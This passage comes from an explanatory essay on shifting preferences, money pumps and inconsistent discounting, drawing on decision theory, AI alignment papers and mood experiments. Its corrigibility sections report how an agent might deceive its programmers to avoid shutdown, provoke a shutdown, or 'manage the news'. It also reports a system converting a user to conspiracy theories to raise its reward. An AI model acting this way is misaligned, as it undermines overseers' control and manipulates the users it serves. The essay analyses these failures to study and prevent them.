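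Requiring her approval both before and after would block this nudge, but Pettigrew shows that it would allow another that seems worse. The table gives the value that two people place on each life, using Pettigrew's illustrative numbers. If they don't adopt, their values don't change.

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
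| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers adopting at both times. But adopting would take her from a life she values highly to one she values at 12, while staying child-free would leave her with only slight regret. A choice can therefore harm someone who prefers it at both times, because her rankings do not show how far the value she places on everything has fallen.

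Pettigrew's solution follows from his view that a person should choose on behalf of all her past, present and future selves. He replaces her values at each moment with a weighted average of those selves' values, and still requires her approval both before and after the nudge. If the unhappy parent's present self gets three times the weight of her future self, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 to her beforehand. Staying child-free is worth 120, so the nudge fails to get her approval beforehand.

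With the same weights, though, the happy parent's adoption is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 beforehand, against 12 for staying child-free. Pettigrew accepts that the government may then nudge her to adopt, although this was the case that made the original test look wrong. The nudge would pass the test unless she gave her future self less than a thirtieth of the weight. A manipulator can overcome even a low weight by inducing a strong enough preference. At a weight of 1/100, making her value parenthood at more than 408 would be enough.

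The test also depends on weights that the government may not know and that she may never have settled. Pettigrew would allow a nudge in the second case only if there were strong evidence that she would have chosen weights that favour it. Otherwise the government would be shaping its citizens' ends, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. This safeguard seems to me the more robust one because it limits who may cause the change instead of relying on the approval of the person who has changed.

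*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives another reason to distrust later approval: an AI system might change its users' views about what counts as manipulation, so that they come to see covert influence as legitimate persuasion.

### An agent's interest in its own state

An agent may also be able to change its own state, and whether it wants to depends on how it scores the future. Suppose the life it expects scores 6 under its present utility function, and it could switch to an easily satisfied function under which a life of doing almost nothing scores 9. If the agent scores each outcome by the function active at the time, it will switch. If it scores everything by its present function, under which a life of doing almost nothing scores 1, it will give up as much as 5 units of utility to prevent the switch.

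*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem in an artificial agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, its programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent's utility is given by U_N, a function for normal work, unless the button is pressed, in which case it is given by U_S, which rewards shutting down. The button works like an induced mood because it determines what the agent will want when it acts the second time. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* points out that the results follow from maximising expected utility and don't depend on anything peculiar to shutdown.

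Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 1/2. The agent can lower that probability to 1/10 or raise it to 9/10, but doing either reduces the value of its normal work by 1. The table gives its expected utility for three possible values of shutting down.

| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
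|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutting down is worth too little, the agent gives up some value to prevent it, perhaps by deceiving the programmers. If it is worth too much, the agent gives up some value to cause it, and might behave alarmingly so that the programmers press the button. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. In this example, the agent leaves the button alone only if shutting down is worth between 7.75 and 10.25. The less value the agent loses by interfering, the closer the values of the two cases must be, and that balance is hard to keep. For example, an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery has a new reason to avoid being shut down.

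*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends building an agent that wants to be shut down, on the grounds that a dangerous one would then switch itself off instead of harming people. It argues that the risk of such an agent manipulating people into pressing the shutdown button is less serious than it looks.

### Compensating an agent for the switch

Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) proposes keeping the two cases equal automatically. In its example, a person has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI would normally have a reason to seize the detonator, but not if it were indifferent to the explosion.

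In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where a is the agent's first action and

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

In the agent's utility function, the first term makes up for the normal work it expects to lose, and the second cancels what it expects to gain from shutting down. If normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4, f is 6, and the agent's utility is 10 whether or not the button is pressed. If influencing the button lowered utility by 1, the agent would get 9 in either case, so it leaves the button alone. After a press it still shuts down, because f depends only on its first action and can't affect its choice of the second.

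Soares and colleagues identify two main faults in this design. The first is that the agent has no reason to keep the switch working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery and can raise the value of its normal work from 10 to 11 by leaving out the command that stops the machines. If someone then pressed the button, the result might be worth −1,000 by U_S. But f would rise to 1,011, so the agent would count the outcome as worth 11 whether or not the button was pressed, and it would leave the command out.

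The other fault is that the agent has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected value of normal work, given no press, is then 10, and f makes the case with a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't make heads more likely.

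Both faults arise because the agent plans as if nobody will press the button. It is designed to be what would be called a naive chooser in a person. If the concertgoer were compensated in this way for becoming low, she would buy a ticket for $55 while elated, even if she knew that the trader was about to lower her mood and buy it back for $45, and she would pay nothing to stop him. The compensation removes her reason to tamper with her own moods, but it also removes her reason to protect them from other people.

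Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might stop the agent from managing the news. They think the failure to preserve the switch is harder to repair, because compensating the agent for lost utility is central to the method. They report that Armstrong's own version avoids that failure but still leads the agent to act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

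### Which version of a person should an AI system serve?

An AI system that tries to satisfy a person faces the same choice between utility functions, and may be able to influence which one the person has. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards. Their version has

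- a set of world states s and a set of actions a
- a set of cognitive states θ, which cover anything in the person that affects her evaluations
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state
- probabilities for the next s and θ, given the current ones and the AI system's action.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, he scores each step 10 if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him the theories. As a believer, he scores each step −100 if the system does nothing and 100 if it shows him the theories. Each version of Bob applies his scores even to times when he would be in the other state. His ranking therefore depends on which state he is in when he judges, and no fixed function of outcome and state fits both versions.

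A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Over three steps, converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing scores 30. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with seven others.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
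| Final reward | Her last self's | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Her first self's | Can lock in her early views |
| Natural shifts | The selves she would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on them, and can still permit bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each step, but the system may not alter how she changes | Often permits little except inaction |
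| Myopic reward | Her present self's, one step at a time | Misses later harm |
| Privileged reward | One self's, chosen as correct | Someone must make the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become | Often permits only inaction |

Scoring by the first self can still give a system reason to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition will urge him to become a poet and keep him at it while he is miserable. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, because without the system Derek would have kept his ambition.

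Short-sightedness doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead won't convert Bob, because the benefit comes too late, but it will serve clickbait that pleases a user now and destroys her trust later. A longer horizon lets the system account for that loss of trust, but also makes slower kinds of manipulation worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with one irreversible change, a system maximising real-time reward will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the average reward afterwards is higher than any average it could get without the change.

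ParetoUD, their own proposal, allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as inaction under the reward function of every state the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for another. Natural Bob objects to any conversion, so the system must do nothing. The rule is strict, but it would allow the adoption in Pettigrew's example of the unhappy parent, since she ranks parenthood higher both before and after. Like the simpler before-and-after test, it compares options only within each self, so it doesn't detect when all of them become less valuable.

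No formula could judge every case correctly from the rewards alone. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is scrolling on her sofa while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge when she is tired, but does when she is energised. If her rewards have the same values as Bob's, the two cases are mathematically identical, yet many people would approve of the nudge and condemn the conspiracy theories.

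Including the person's cognitive state in a single reward function doesn't solve the problem either. If the function scores each step by the person's state at that step, it is the real-time objective, which converts Bob. Carroll and colleagues agree that ordinary satiation, such as not wanting breakfast after eating it, generally shouldn't count as a change of reward function. But current methods of learning rewards from people's behaviour cannot reliably separate lasting preferences from hunger, mood and bias.

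### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and that AI systems in regular use can't avoid influencing people. They propose to regulate the influence instead. They divide a person's preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values, and let the system pursue her well-being only within certain limits. One limit caps the conflict between these layers, added up over time:

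Σ γᵗD(t) ≤ ε,

where D(t) measures the conflict at time t, γ reduces the weight of later conflict if desired, and ε is the most that the system may cause. Another requires that she should not reject the whole course of events when she looks back on it with her final preferences.

Bob could pass both tests, because a thorough convert has little inner conflict and is glad he converted. Much therefore depends on the further limits Kanwal and Tran propose, which would restrict manipulation and how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. They offer only a sketch of a theory, and someone still has to decide where to set the limits.

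Bob's and Diana's cases differ in how the change comes about, which the reward numbers don't show. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow legitimate changes in moral preference, such as those that come from careful deliberation, and may ignore others. To tell them apart, the system's designers need to know how each change came about.

In practice, researchers may have to rely on what people say. The instructions for labelling conversations in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) count a user's values as distorted only if the user links regret or discomfort to the AI system's influence, for example by saying they felt talked into a moral position. This avoids treating every change of mind as manipulation, but it would miss Bob, who has no regrets, and people who never notice the influence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes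 an experiment in which short conversations moved participants' moral judgements in a chosen direction, and the shift was still present 14 days later. The paper adds that users may be unaware of such influence.

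## Can goals be weighted by context without loss?

An agent's priorities can shift without anyone manipulating it. An agent with several goals may give each more weight in some contexts than in others. For example, some people care most about work at the office and most about family at home. The internal state is then the active goal.

A musician who also runs races has two goals, to play well (A) and to run well (B). She has ten prepaid sessions at a rehearsal studio and ten at a gym, usable at any time, and each session advances the matching goal by one unit. In the concert season (context 1) she weights A at 0.8 and B at 0.2. In the racing season (context 2) she reverses the weights. A trader makes her one offer in each season.

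| Context | Offer | Value by her weights at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 A for −2 B | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |
| 2 | −2 A for +1 B | −0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 |

She accepts both offers and ends the year with nine sessions of each kind, which is worse by either weighting. If the trader comes back every year, she has one session of each left after nine years.

No fixed positive weights would lead her to accept both trades. If the weights are a and b, she accepts the first trade only if a ≥ 2b and the second only if b ≥ 2a. Together these give a ≥ 4a, which is impossible when a is positive.

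The trader can exploit the agent because the ratio of her weights changes between seasons. In the concert season she would trade up to four gym sessions for one studio session, and in the racing season she would trade a studio session for as little as a quarter of a gym session. Doubling both weights in one season would not change which trades she accepts.

The loss disappears if each weighting applies only to what happens within its own context. Suppose that every session expires at the end of the season in which she trades it. Progress in each season is then a separate good, and one fixed function covers all four:

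U = 0.8A₁ + 0.2B₁ + 0.2A₂ + 0.8B₂,

where A₁ is her progress on goal A in context 1, and so on. Each trade now raises U by 0.4. Over the year she still makes one unit less progress on each goal, but yearly totals are not what she cares about, since she mostly wants to play well when there are concerts and run well when there are races.

The same function protects her if the sessions don't expire. She will save each one for the season when it is worth 0.8. If she traded two gym sessions for a studio session, she would lose 1.6 and gain 0.8, so she refuses even at the height of the concert season. Her weights may depend on when the progress happens, which is part of the state at outcome, but not on when she decides.

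Engineers deliberately build some learning systems whose goal weights change. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) describes methods that feed the current weights into a single policy so it can adapt to new priorities without retraining. Such a system could make both of the musician's trades if it kept its resources when the weights changed and judged each trade only by the current weights.

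### Losses without a trader

Inconsistent weights can also waste resources when nobody is trying to exploit the agent. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives he saves. If he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could have saved more lives with less money. To save as many lives as possible, he must act as if a life had the same price throughout the hospital.

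*A fungibility theorem* extends this to several goals. If an agent can choose between policies at random, any policy it cannot improve for one goal without doing worse on another maximises a weighted sum of the goals, with fixed, non-negative weights. For two goals, A and B, each policy can be plotted as a point showing its expected results for each goal. Random mixtures make the set of attainable points convex, so a straight line can touch the set's outer edge at the point for any such policy. The slope of that line gives the weights.

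An agent can choose efficiently in each context and still have an inefficient policy, where a policy is a plan for every context it may meet. Suppose an agent has a budget of 8 in each of two contexts. In the first, a unit of A costs 2 and a unit of B costs 1, and in the second the prices are reversed. If the agent maximizes the product A × B in each context, a standard rule for dividing gains between two bargainers, it buys 2 A and 4 B, then 4 A and 2 B, for a total of 6 of each. With fixed equal weights, it would buy only the cheaper good each time and end up with 8 of each.

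### When goals discount time differently

Fixed weights are still not enough if the goals differ in how steeply they discount the future. Suppose an agent gives two goals equal weight, but one has a discount factor of 0.5 per period and the other 0.9. The agent can have either 10 units in period 2 or 13 in period 3, and a unit serves both goals equally well.

| Judged in | 10 in period 2 | 13 in period 3 |
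|---|---|---|
| Period 0 | 10 × (0.25 + 0.81) = 10.60 | 13 × (0.125 + 0.729) = 11.10 |
| Period 1 | 10 × (0.5 + 0.9) = 14.00 | 13 × (0.25 + 0.81) = 13.78 |
| Period 2 | 10 × (1 + 1) = 20.00 | 13 × (0.5 + 0.9) = 18.20 |

In period 0 the agent plans to wait for the 13, but in period 2 it takes the 10. Neither goal alone would cause this reversal, since the impatient goal always favors the 10 and the patient goal always favors the 13. When the 10 is two periods away, the impatient goal counts for less than a third as much as the patient one (0.25 against 0.81), but once the 10 is available, the two count equally. Strotz's condition for consistent planning, that the weight on the future must fall by the same factor each period, holds for each goal but not for their average.

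A trader could profit from this. In period 0 the agent would give as much as 10.47 units of period-2 consumption for the 13, and in period 2 it would sell the 13 for anything over 9.1.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, study people who share a single stream of consumption and each have a constant discount factor. They point out that these "people" may also be motives within one person. They prove that if the discount factors differ, every Pareto-efficient, non-dictatorial method of combining the members' utilities is time-inconsistent. A method is Pareto-efficient if it follows any preference that all the members share, and dictatorial if it adopts the preferences of one of them.

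A compromise discount factor would make the agent consistent, but the agent would sometimes reject an option that every goal favours. Jackson and Yariv's example compares streams over three periods. With round numbers, the streams' totals are as follows.

| Discount factor | (10, 10, 10) | (11, 4, 16) | (12, 4, 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 1/2 | 17.5 | 17 | 17.25 |
| 1 | 30 | 31 | 29 |

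An agent with two goals, one with a discount factor of 0 and the other with a discount factor of 1, does better on both with the reward sequence (11, 4, 16) than with (10, 10, 10). But if it uses a discount factor of 1/2 as a compromise, it will choose (10, 10, 10).

Majority voting fails too. If the agent chooses by majority vote among its three goals, (11, 4, 16) beats (10, 10, 10), (12, 4, 13) beats (11, 4, 16), and (10, 10, 10) beats (12, 4, 13), each by two votes to one. The simplest kind of money pump would therefore work on this agent, even though its goals never change.

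When the agent adds up its goals with fixed weights, the inconsistency always takes the form of present bias. For example, if the goals' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average discount applied to a reward t periods away is 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting. Someone who seems to discount hyperbolically may therefore be averaging several motives that are each consistent.

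In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv studied how people combine time preferences by asking 60 participants at a Los Angeles laboratory to make 38 choices on behalf of groups of three. Tokens of different colours stood for consumption in different periods, and each group member's exchange rates stood for a discount factor. In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received 80 cents whatever the participant chose. Participants chose between 105 tokens immediately and 160 one period later, and in a separate choice, between the same two options both delayed by one period.

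| | Earlier tokens | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original choice | 105, 105, 80 | 32, 144, 80 |
| Both delayed | 21, 95, 80 | 6, 130, 80 |

A planner who wants the largest total takes the earlier tokens in the original choice (290 cents against 256) and the later ones after the delay (216 against 196). More than a third of participants chose this way. Across all the paired choices, 75% of participants were present-biased and only one was time-consistent. The rest were biased towards the future or showed mixed inconsistencies. Just under a third behaved as if they cared only about the total, while the others also disliked unequal payoffs.

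Nobody in the experiment waited, because the delays existed only in the exchange rates. This let Jackson and Yariv control each member's time preference exactly. But it means the results show how people weigh one person's gain against another's, and that those judgements imply present bias. They don't show that planners change their minds as a date approaches.

### Remembering how much time has passed

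Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the theorem rules out less than it seems to, because its definition of consistency combines two requirements. One is time consistency, which means that the agent does not come to prefer a different plan merely because time has passed. The other is time invariance, which means that the agent applies the same ranking at every date, measured from that date. A person who always wants to start a diet tomorrow is time-invariant but not time-consistent. An agent with one constant discount factor has both properties, but an agent that combines different factors can have only one.

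To be consistent, the agent must let its weights change. Millner and Heal show that after τ periods, each goal's weight must be proportional to

wᵢ × βᵢ^τ,

where wᵢ is its original weight and βᵢ its discount factor. In the example with 10 and 13 units, the agent remembers in period 2 that two periods have passed, and weights the goals at 0.25 and 0.81 instead of equally. The 10 units are now worth

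0.25 × 10 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.60,

and the 13 units, one period away, are worth

0.25 × 0.5 × 13 + 0.81 × 0.9 × 13 = 11.10.

These are the same figures as in period 0, so the agent waits as planned. It also values the 13 at 10.47 units of period-2 consumption in both periods, so the trader can't profit. Unlike the musician, who lost sessions because her weights changed, this agent goes wrong if its weights stay the same.

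Whether an agent should want this kind of consistency depends on what the goals represent. Millner and Heal imagine twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives them equal shares. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers. A time-consistent planner leaves things as they are, since Ada had her share and enjoyed it early. A time-invariant planner who still weights the twins equally would want to give Ada some of Bertha's savings. Millner and Heal find time invariance hard to defend in such cases, but more plausible between generations, where the people deciding later are not the ones who benefited earlier.

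Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, reaches a similar result for artificial agents that learn from rewards. He assumes four things:

- The preferences attached to each goal, and the agent's combined preferences, satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- They are dynamically consistent.
- If two prospects are equally good for every goal, the agent is indifferent between them (Pareto indifference).
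- The method works for any set of goals, and every goal can make a difference to the result.

No way of combining the goals satisfies all four assumptions if the agent's preferences depend only on its current situation. By a theorem of John Harsanyi's, the first and third assumptions imply that the agent's value is a weighted sum of the goals' values, with the same weights w₁ and w₂ in every situation. Suppose a change of plan would add d₁ and d₂ to the two goals' values tomorrow. It adds w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂ to the agent's value today, because each goal has its own discount factor. It also adds w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ to the agent's value tomorrow, which the agent discounts by its own factor γ, giving γ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) today. These two amounts are equal for every d₁ and d₂ only if γ₁ = γ = γ₂.

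Pitis illustrates the problem with an example called the Procrastinator's Peril. Each day an agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3. It multiplies rewards from play by 0.5 for each day of delay and rewards from work by 0.9, then adds the two totals.

| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
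| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day and then work. But the next morning the agent faces the same table, so it plays again, and it ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

The agent can avoid this by multiplying each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor at the end of every day. On the second day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts working.

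A reward is called Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. The rewards for work and for play are both Markovian, but the combined reward is not, because a day of play counts for less once the agent has already had one. Pitis concludes that agents with goals like these need rewards that depend on history. The agent doesn't need to store its full history, only one number for each goal. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) describes similar additions to an agent's state for other objectives that are not simple sums over time. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to give learning systems hyperbolic discounting overlooked their need for policies that depend on time. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's a matter of timescale* that, where benefits are not simply additive, the main existing methods cannot handle effects on different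 timescales within one problem.

The remedy gives the agent's initial preferences lasting control. After ten days, the weight on play has fallen to 1/357 of the weight on work. That may suit a procrastinator, but an agent that treated food as an impatient goal in this way would soon stop eating.

Pitis therefore suggests a compromise called historical discounting. After each step, the agent averages the shrunken weights with the weights it would use if it were starting afresh, giving the shrunken ones a share η. He tests this on a procrastinator whose tastes shift over ten days, from wanting to play now to wanting to play once every ten days. At η = 0, it plays five days in a row before settling into the new routine, and its plan is worth 2.64 by its first-day preferences. At η = 1, it plays once and then works forever, a plan worth 3.20. At η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then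 takes up the new routine, a plan worth 3.11. The agent with η = 0.9 is not perfectly consistent, but it keeps most of what it first wanted, and its new tastes eventually count.

### Committees of subagents

Another approach is to treat each goal or weighting as a subagent with its own fixed utility function, and then work out how the subagents should decide together. The musician in effect lets two subagents take turns, each trading on behalf of both.

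Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give a reason to think taking turns is a poor arrangement. They describe each subagent by how likely it would be to bring about each outcome if it acted alone, and measure its welfare by the expected logarithm of those probabilities. Suppose two subagents would each stay at home 90% of the time. The first would go to the cinema 8% of the time and the gym 2%, while the second would go to the cinema 2% of the time and the gym 8%.

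If a coin decides which subagent acts, the agent goes to the cinema 5% of the time and the gym 5% of the time, and each subagent's welfare falls from −0.375 to −0.417. If the agent instead multiplies the subagents' probabilities for each outcome, takes square roots and rescales the results so they sum to 1, it stays at home 92% of the time, and each subagent's welfare rises to −0.360. Lee and colleagues prove that choosing a subagent at random never benefits one without harming another, whereas multiplying can benefit all of them, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. Their welfare measure assumes that the more probability a subagent gives an outcome, the more it wants that outcome. This assumption suits networks trained to predict text better than it suits people.

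John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a committee in which every subagent has a veto. As *Why Not Subagents?* recounts, he argued that any system that cannot be exploited, but has no preference between some of its options, can be described as such a committee. (The same gaps in an agent's preferences also serve as a reply to some money-pump arguments.)

Giving each subagent a veto would protect the musician. The first trade, +1 A for −2 B, is worth 0.4 by her concert-season weights but −1.4 by her racing-season weights, so the racing subagent blocks it. The concert subagent blocks the second trade for the same reason. If every trade must leave each subagent at least as well off, no series of trades can leave any of them worse off than at the start.

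Unanimity also makes her turn down good opportunities. Suppose she is offered 3 A for 1 B in one season and 3 B for 1 A in the other. The table gives the value of each trade to each subagent.

| Trade | Concert subagent | Racing subagent |
|---|---|---|
| +3 A for −1 B | +2.2 | −0.2 |
| −1 A for +3 B | −0.2 | +2.2 |
| Both | +2.0 | +2.0 |

Each subagent vetoes the other's trade, even though the two trades together would give her two more sessions of each kind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth accepts a colleague's argument that the subagents should make a contract. If each agrees in advance not to veto the other's trade, both gain.

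A simple exchange of promises may not be enough if one offer is much more likely than the other. Suppose only one offer will come, and it has a 95% chance of being 3 A for 1 B. The racing subagent would then expect to lose 0.08 by giving up its veto. But if the contract includes a coin toss, so that the musician accepts that offer only half the time, the racing subagent expects to gain 0.015 and the concert subagent 1.035.

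*Why Not Subagents?* argues that subagents who can make any such contract will keep making them until the whole system maximises a single utility function. Bargaining between the musician's contexts therefore leads to the fixed weights she lacked. In the case with both offers, equal weights on A and B would produce the same choices as the contract, and she would also reject the two trades that cost her sessions.

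The essay presents this as a sketch rather than a rigorous proof, and lists several weak points. Subagents who expect different offers may not agree on terms. They must care about future trades when they sign the contract, but in the simple model they judge each trade only by its immediate result. They may also fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

An agent whose moods take turns also has difficulty enforcing its commitments. When the racing season comes, the concert subagent has no veto unless something gives it one, and the musician may no longer want to keep a promise she made when she weighted her goals differently. To keep it, she would need a lock like the one on the concert ticket, or the resolve to carry out a plan she would now reject.

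## How much do moods and hunger change real choices?

The concertgoer's two prices, $60 when elated and $40 when low, are made up. The amount a trader could take from real people depends on how much their moods and appetites change the prices they accept, and on whether those prices reflect their state when they choose or their state when the outcome occurs. Psychologists, economists and zoologists have measured such shifts for decades, though few of them were studying money pumps.

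### Sadness and the price of a set of pens

*Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (Lerner, Small and Loewenstein, 2004) reported an experiment with 199 people, most of them Carnegie Mellon students. Each participant watched one of three film clips, about four minutes long. The sad clip showed the death of a boy's mentor, the disgusting one a man using a filthy toilet, and the neutral one fish at the Great Barrier Reef. Participants who saw the sad or disgusting clip also wrote about how they would feel in that situation.

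The experimenters presented the next task as a separate study. Half the participants had received a set of highlighter pens at the start. For each of 28 amounts of cash, from $0.50 to $14, they said whether they would rather keep the pens or take the money. The other participants had only seen the pens, and said whether they would rather receive the pens or the money. The experimenters then picked one of the 28 answers at random and carried it out, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

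The amount at which a participant switched to cash is her selling price if she owned the pens and her choice price if she didn't. After the neutral film, the average selling price was $4.80 and the average choice price was $3.70, even though everyone was choosing between leaving with the pens and leaving with money. This gap is an example of the endowment effect, a common tendency to value things more once one owns them.

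Sad owners asked for less than neutral owners did, and sad non-owners gave up more cash for the pens than neutral non-owners did. This reversed the order of the two prices, putting the choice price above the selling price. Disgust lowered both prices and removed the gap between them. Lerner and colleagues' explanation is that sad people want to change their circumstances, whether by getting rid of something or by acquiring something, while disgusted people want to get rid of what they have and take in nothing new.

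Each participant in this experiment gave only one price, in one mood, so nobody lost money the way the concertgoer does. If a sad person's buying and selling prices both matched the sad averages, a trader could sell her the pens and buy them back for less without waiting for her mood to change. The experiment assigned ownership of the pens at random, so the two averages are a fair guide to what the same people would have said in each position. They don't show that anyone would make both trades in a row. After buying the pens, a sad person might feel less need for a change, or notice that selling them back would lose her money.

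When the owner is in a neutral mood, the endowment effect works against the trader. If he bought the pens from her for $4.80 and sold them back for $3.70, he would lose $1.10. The concertgoer didn't value a ticket more once she owned it, but many real people do value things more once they own them. A trader can profit from their changes of mood only if those changes move their prices by more than ownership does.

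The pens would be just as useful once the sadness had worn off, so the change in price seems to depend on the state at choice. But Lerner and colleagues mention evidence that shopping tends to cheer up depressed compulsive shoppers. If getting something new comforts sad people in general, a sad person gets more out of the pens when she receives them, as a hungry diner gets more out of lamb. A single function U(x, s) could then explain her higher choice price.

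### Later experiments with films

In *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018) retested the choice price with 111 students, different films and an insulated water bottle. Sad participants gave up an average of $6.42 for the bottle, and neutral participants gave up $5.35. Cohen's d is this difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. It was 0.40 here and 0.49 in the original experiment.

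Combining the two experiments gave an effect size (d) of 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.77. If prices follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen sad person will name a higher price than a randomly chosen neutral person about 62% of the time. On this estimate, sadness affects the prices people name, but individual differences affect them more.

Half the students in the 2018 experiment had buttered popcorn and a drink during the film. Garg and colleagues expected the snack to reduce the effect of sadness, on the theory that sad people buy things to make up for a sense of loss and that a treat would also make up for it. But sadness raised the average price by $1.56 among students with popcorn and by $0.61 among those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

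The evidence is still thin. Garg and colleagues did not measure selling prices, so they did not retest the reversal that would let a trader profit from a person who stayed sad. When they combined the experiments with a stricter method that allows the true effect to differ between experiments, the result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07), though they note that this method is very conservative with only two experiments. Even if the true effect is 0.43, an experiment the size of theirs would detect it only about six times in ten. They call for larger replications, perhaps run jointly by several laboratories.

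Other film experiments have found no significant effect on choices. Xu, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Emotions on Stated Preferences for Environmental Change*, showed happy, neutral or sad clips to 298 participants at a New Zealand university. Each participant then made 12 choices between imaginary trips to the beach, weighing cleaner water, clearer water and more fish against a longer drive. The clips did not significantly change how much people would give up for a better beach. Hanley and colleagues had found the same in 2017 with the same clips and choices.

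Xu and colleagues also filmed the participants and used software to read their expressions. The happy clips made people look happier and say they felt happier. The sad clips changed what people said about their feelings but not their measured expressions, so some of the "sad" group may not have been very sad by the time they chose. But people whose faces looked sad or happy while they were choosing didn't make significantly different choices either.

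*Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, with 7,000 people recruited online and an analysis plan written in advance. Five groups watched film clips meant to induce calm, happiness, fear and anxiety, sadness, or a mixture of sadness, anger and disgust, while a control group saw no film. All six groups then took risks with real money. A separate group rated the clips and reported strong emotions of the intended kinds. Yet the five groups that watched clips took no more or less risk than the control group, and risk-taking did not differ significantly between positive and negative emotions.

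These results don't contradict each other directly, because the experimenters measured different things. A sad person might want a water bottle more than usual without caring more about clean beaches or becoming keener to gamble. Lerner and colleagues suggest that sad people want to change their circumstances. That would lead them to put a higher price on something they can take home that day, but it has no obvious implication for an imaginary trip to the beach.

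The results do count against the broader idea that passing moods shift people's tastes, and against one of the invented cases above, the traveller who needs a higher chance of Cardiff on a nervous day than on a calm one. Among 7,000 people, fear and anxiety did not change attitudes to risk in this way. A few minutes of film may be a poor substitute for a frightening week, but the experiments that found an effect on prices also used films, and they had far fewer participants.

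### Hunger at the time of choice

Hunger has a more obvious effect, because it changes how food tastes. Brendl, Markman and Messner (2003) cite experiments in which people who had fasted rated a sweet solution more pleasant than other people did. In another experiment, fasting people liked the smell of orange syrup but disliked it after drinking a glucose solution. These effects depend on the person's state at the time of the outcome, so a fixed function U(x, s) covers them.

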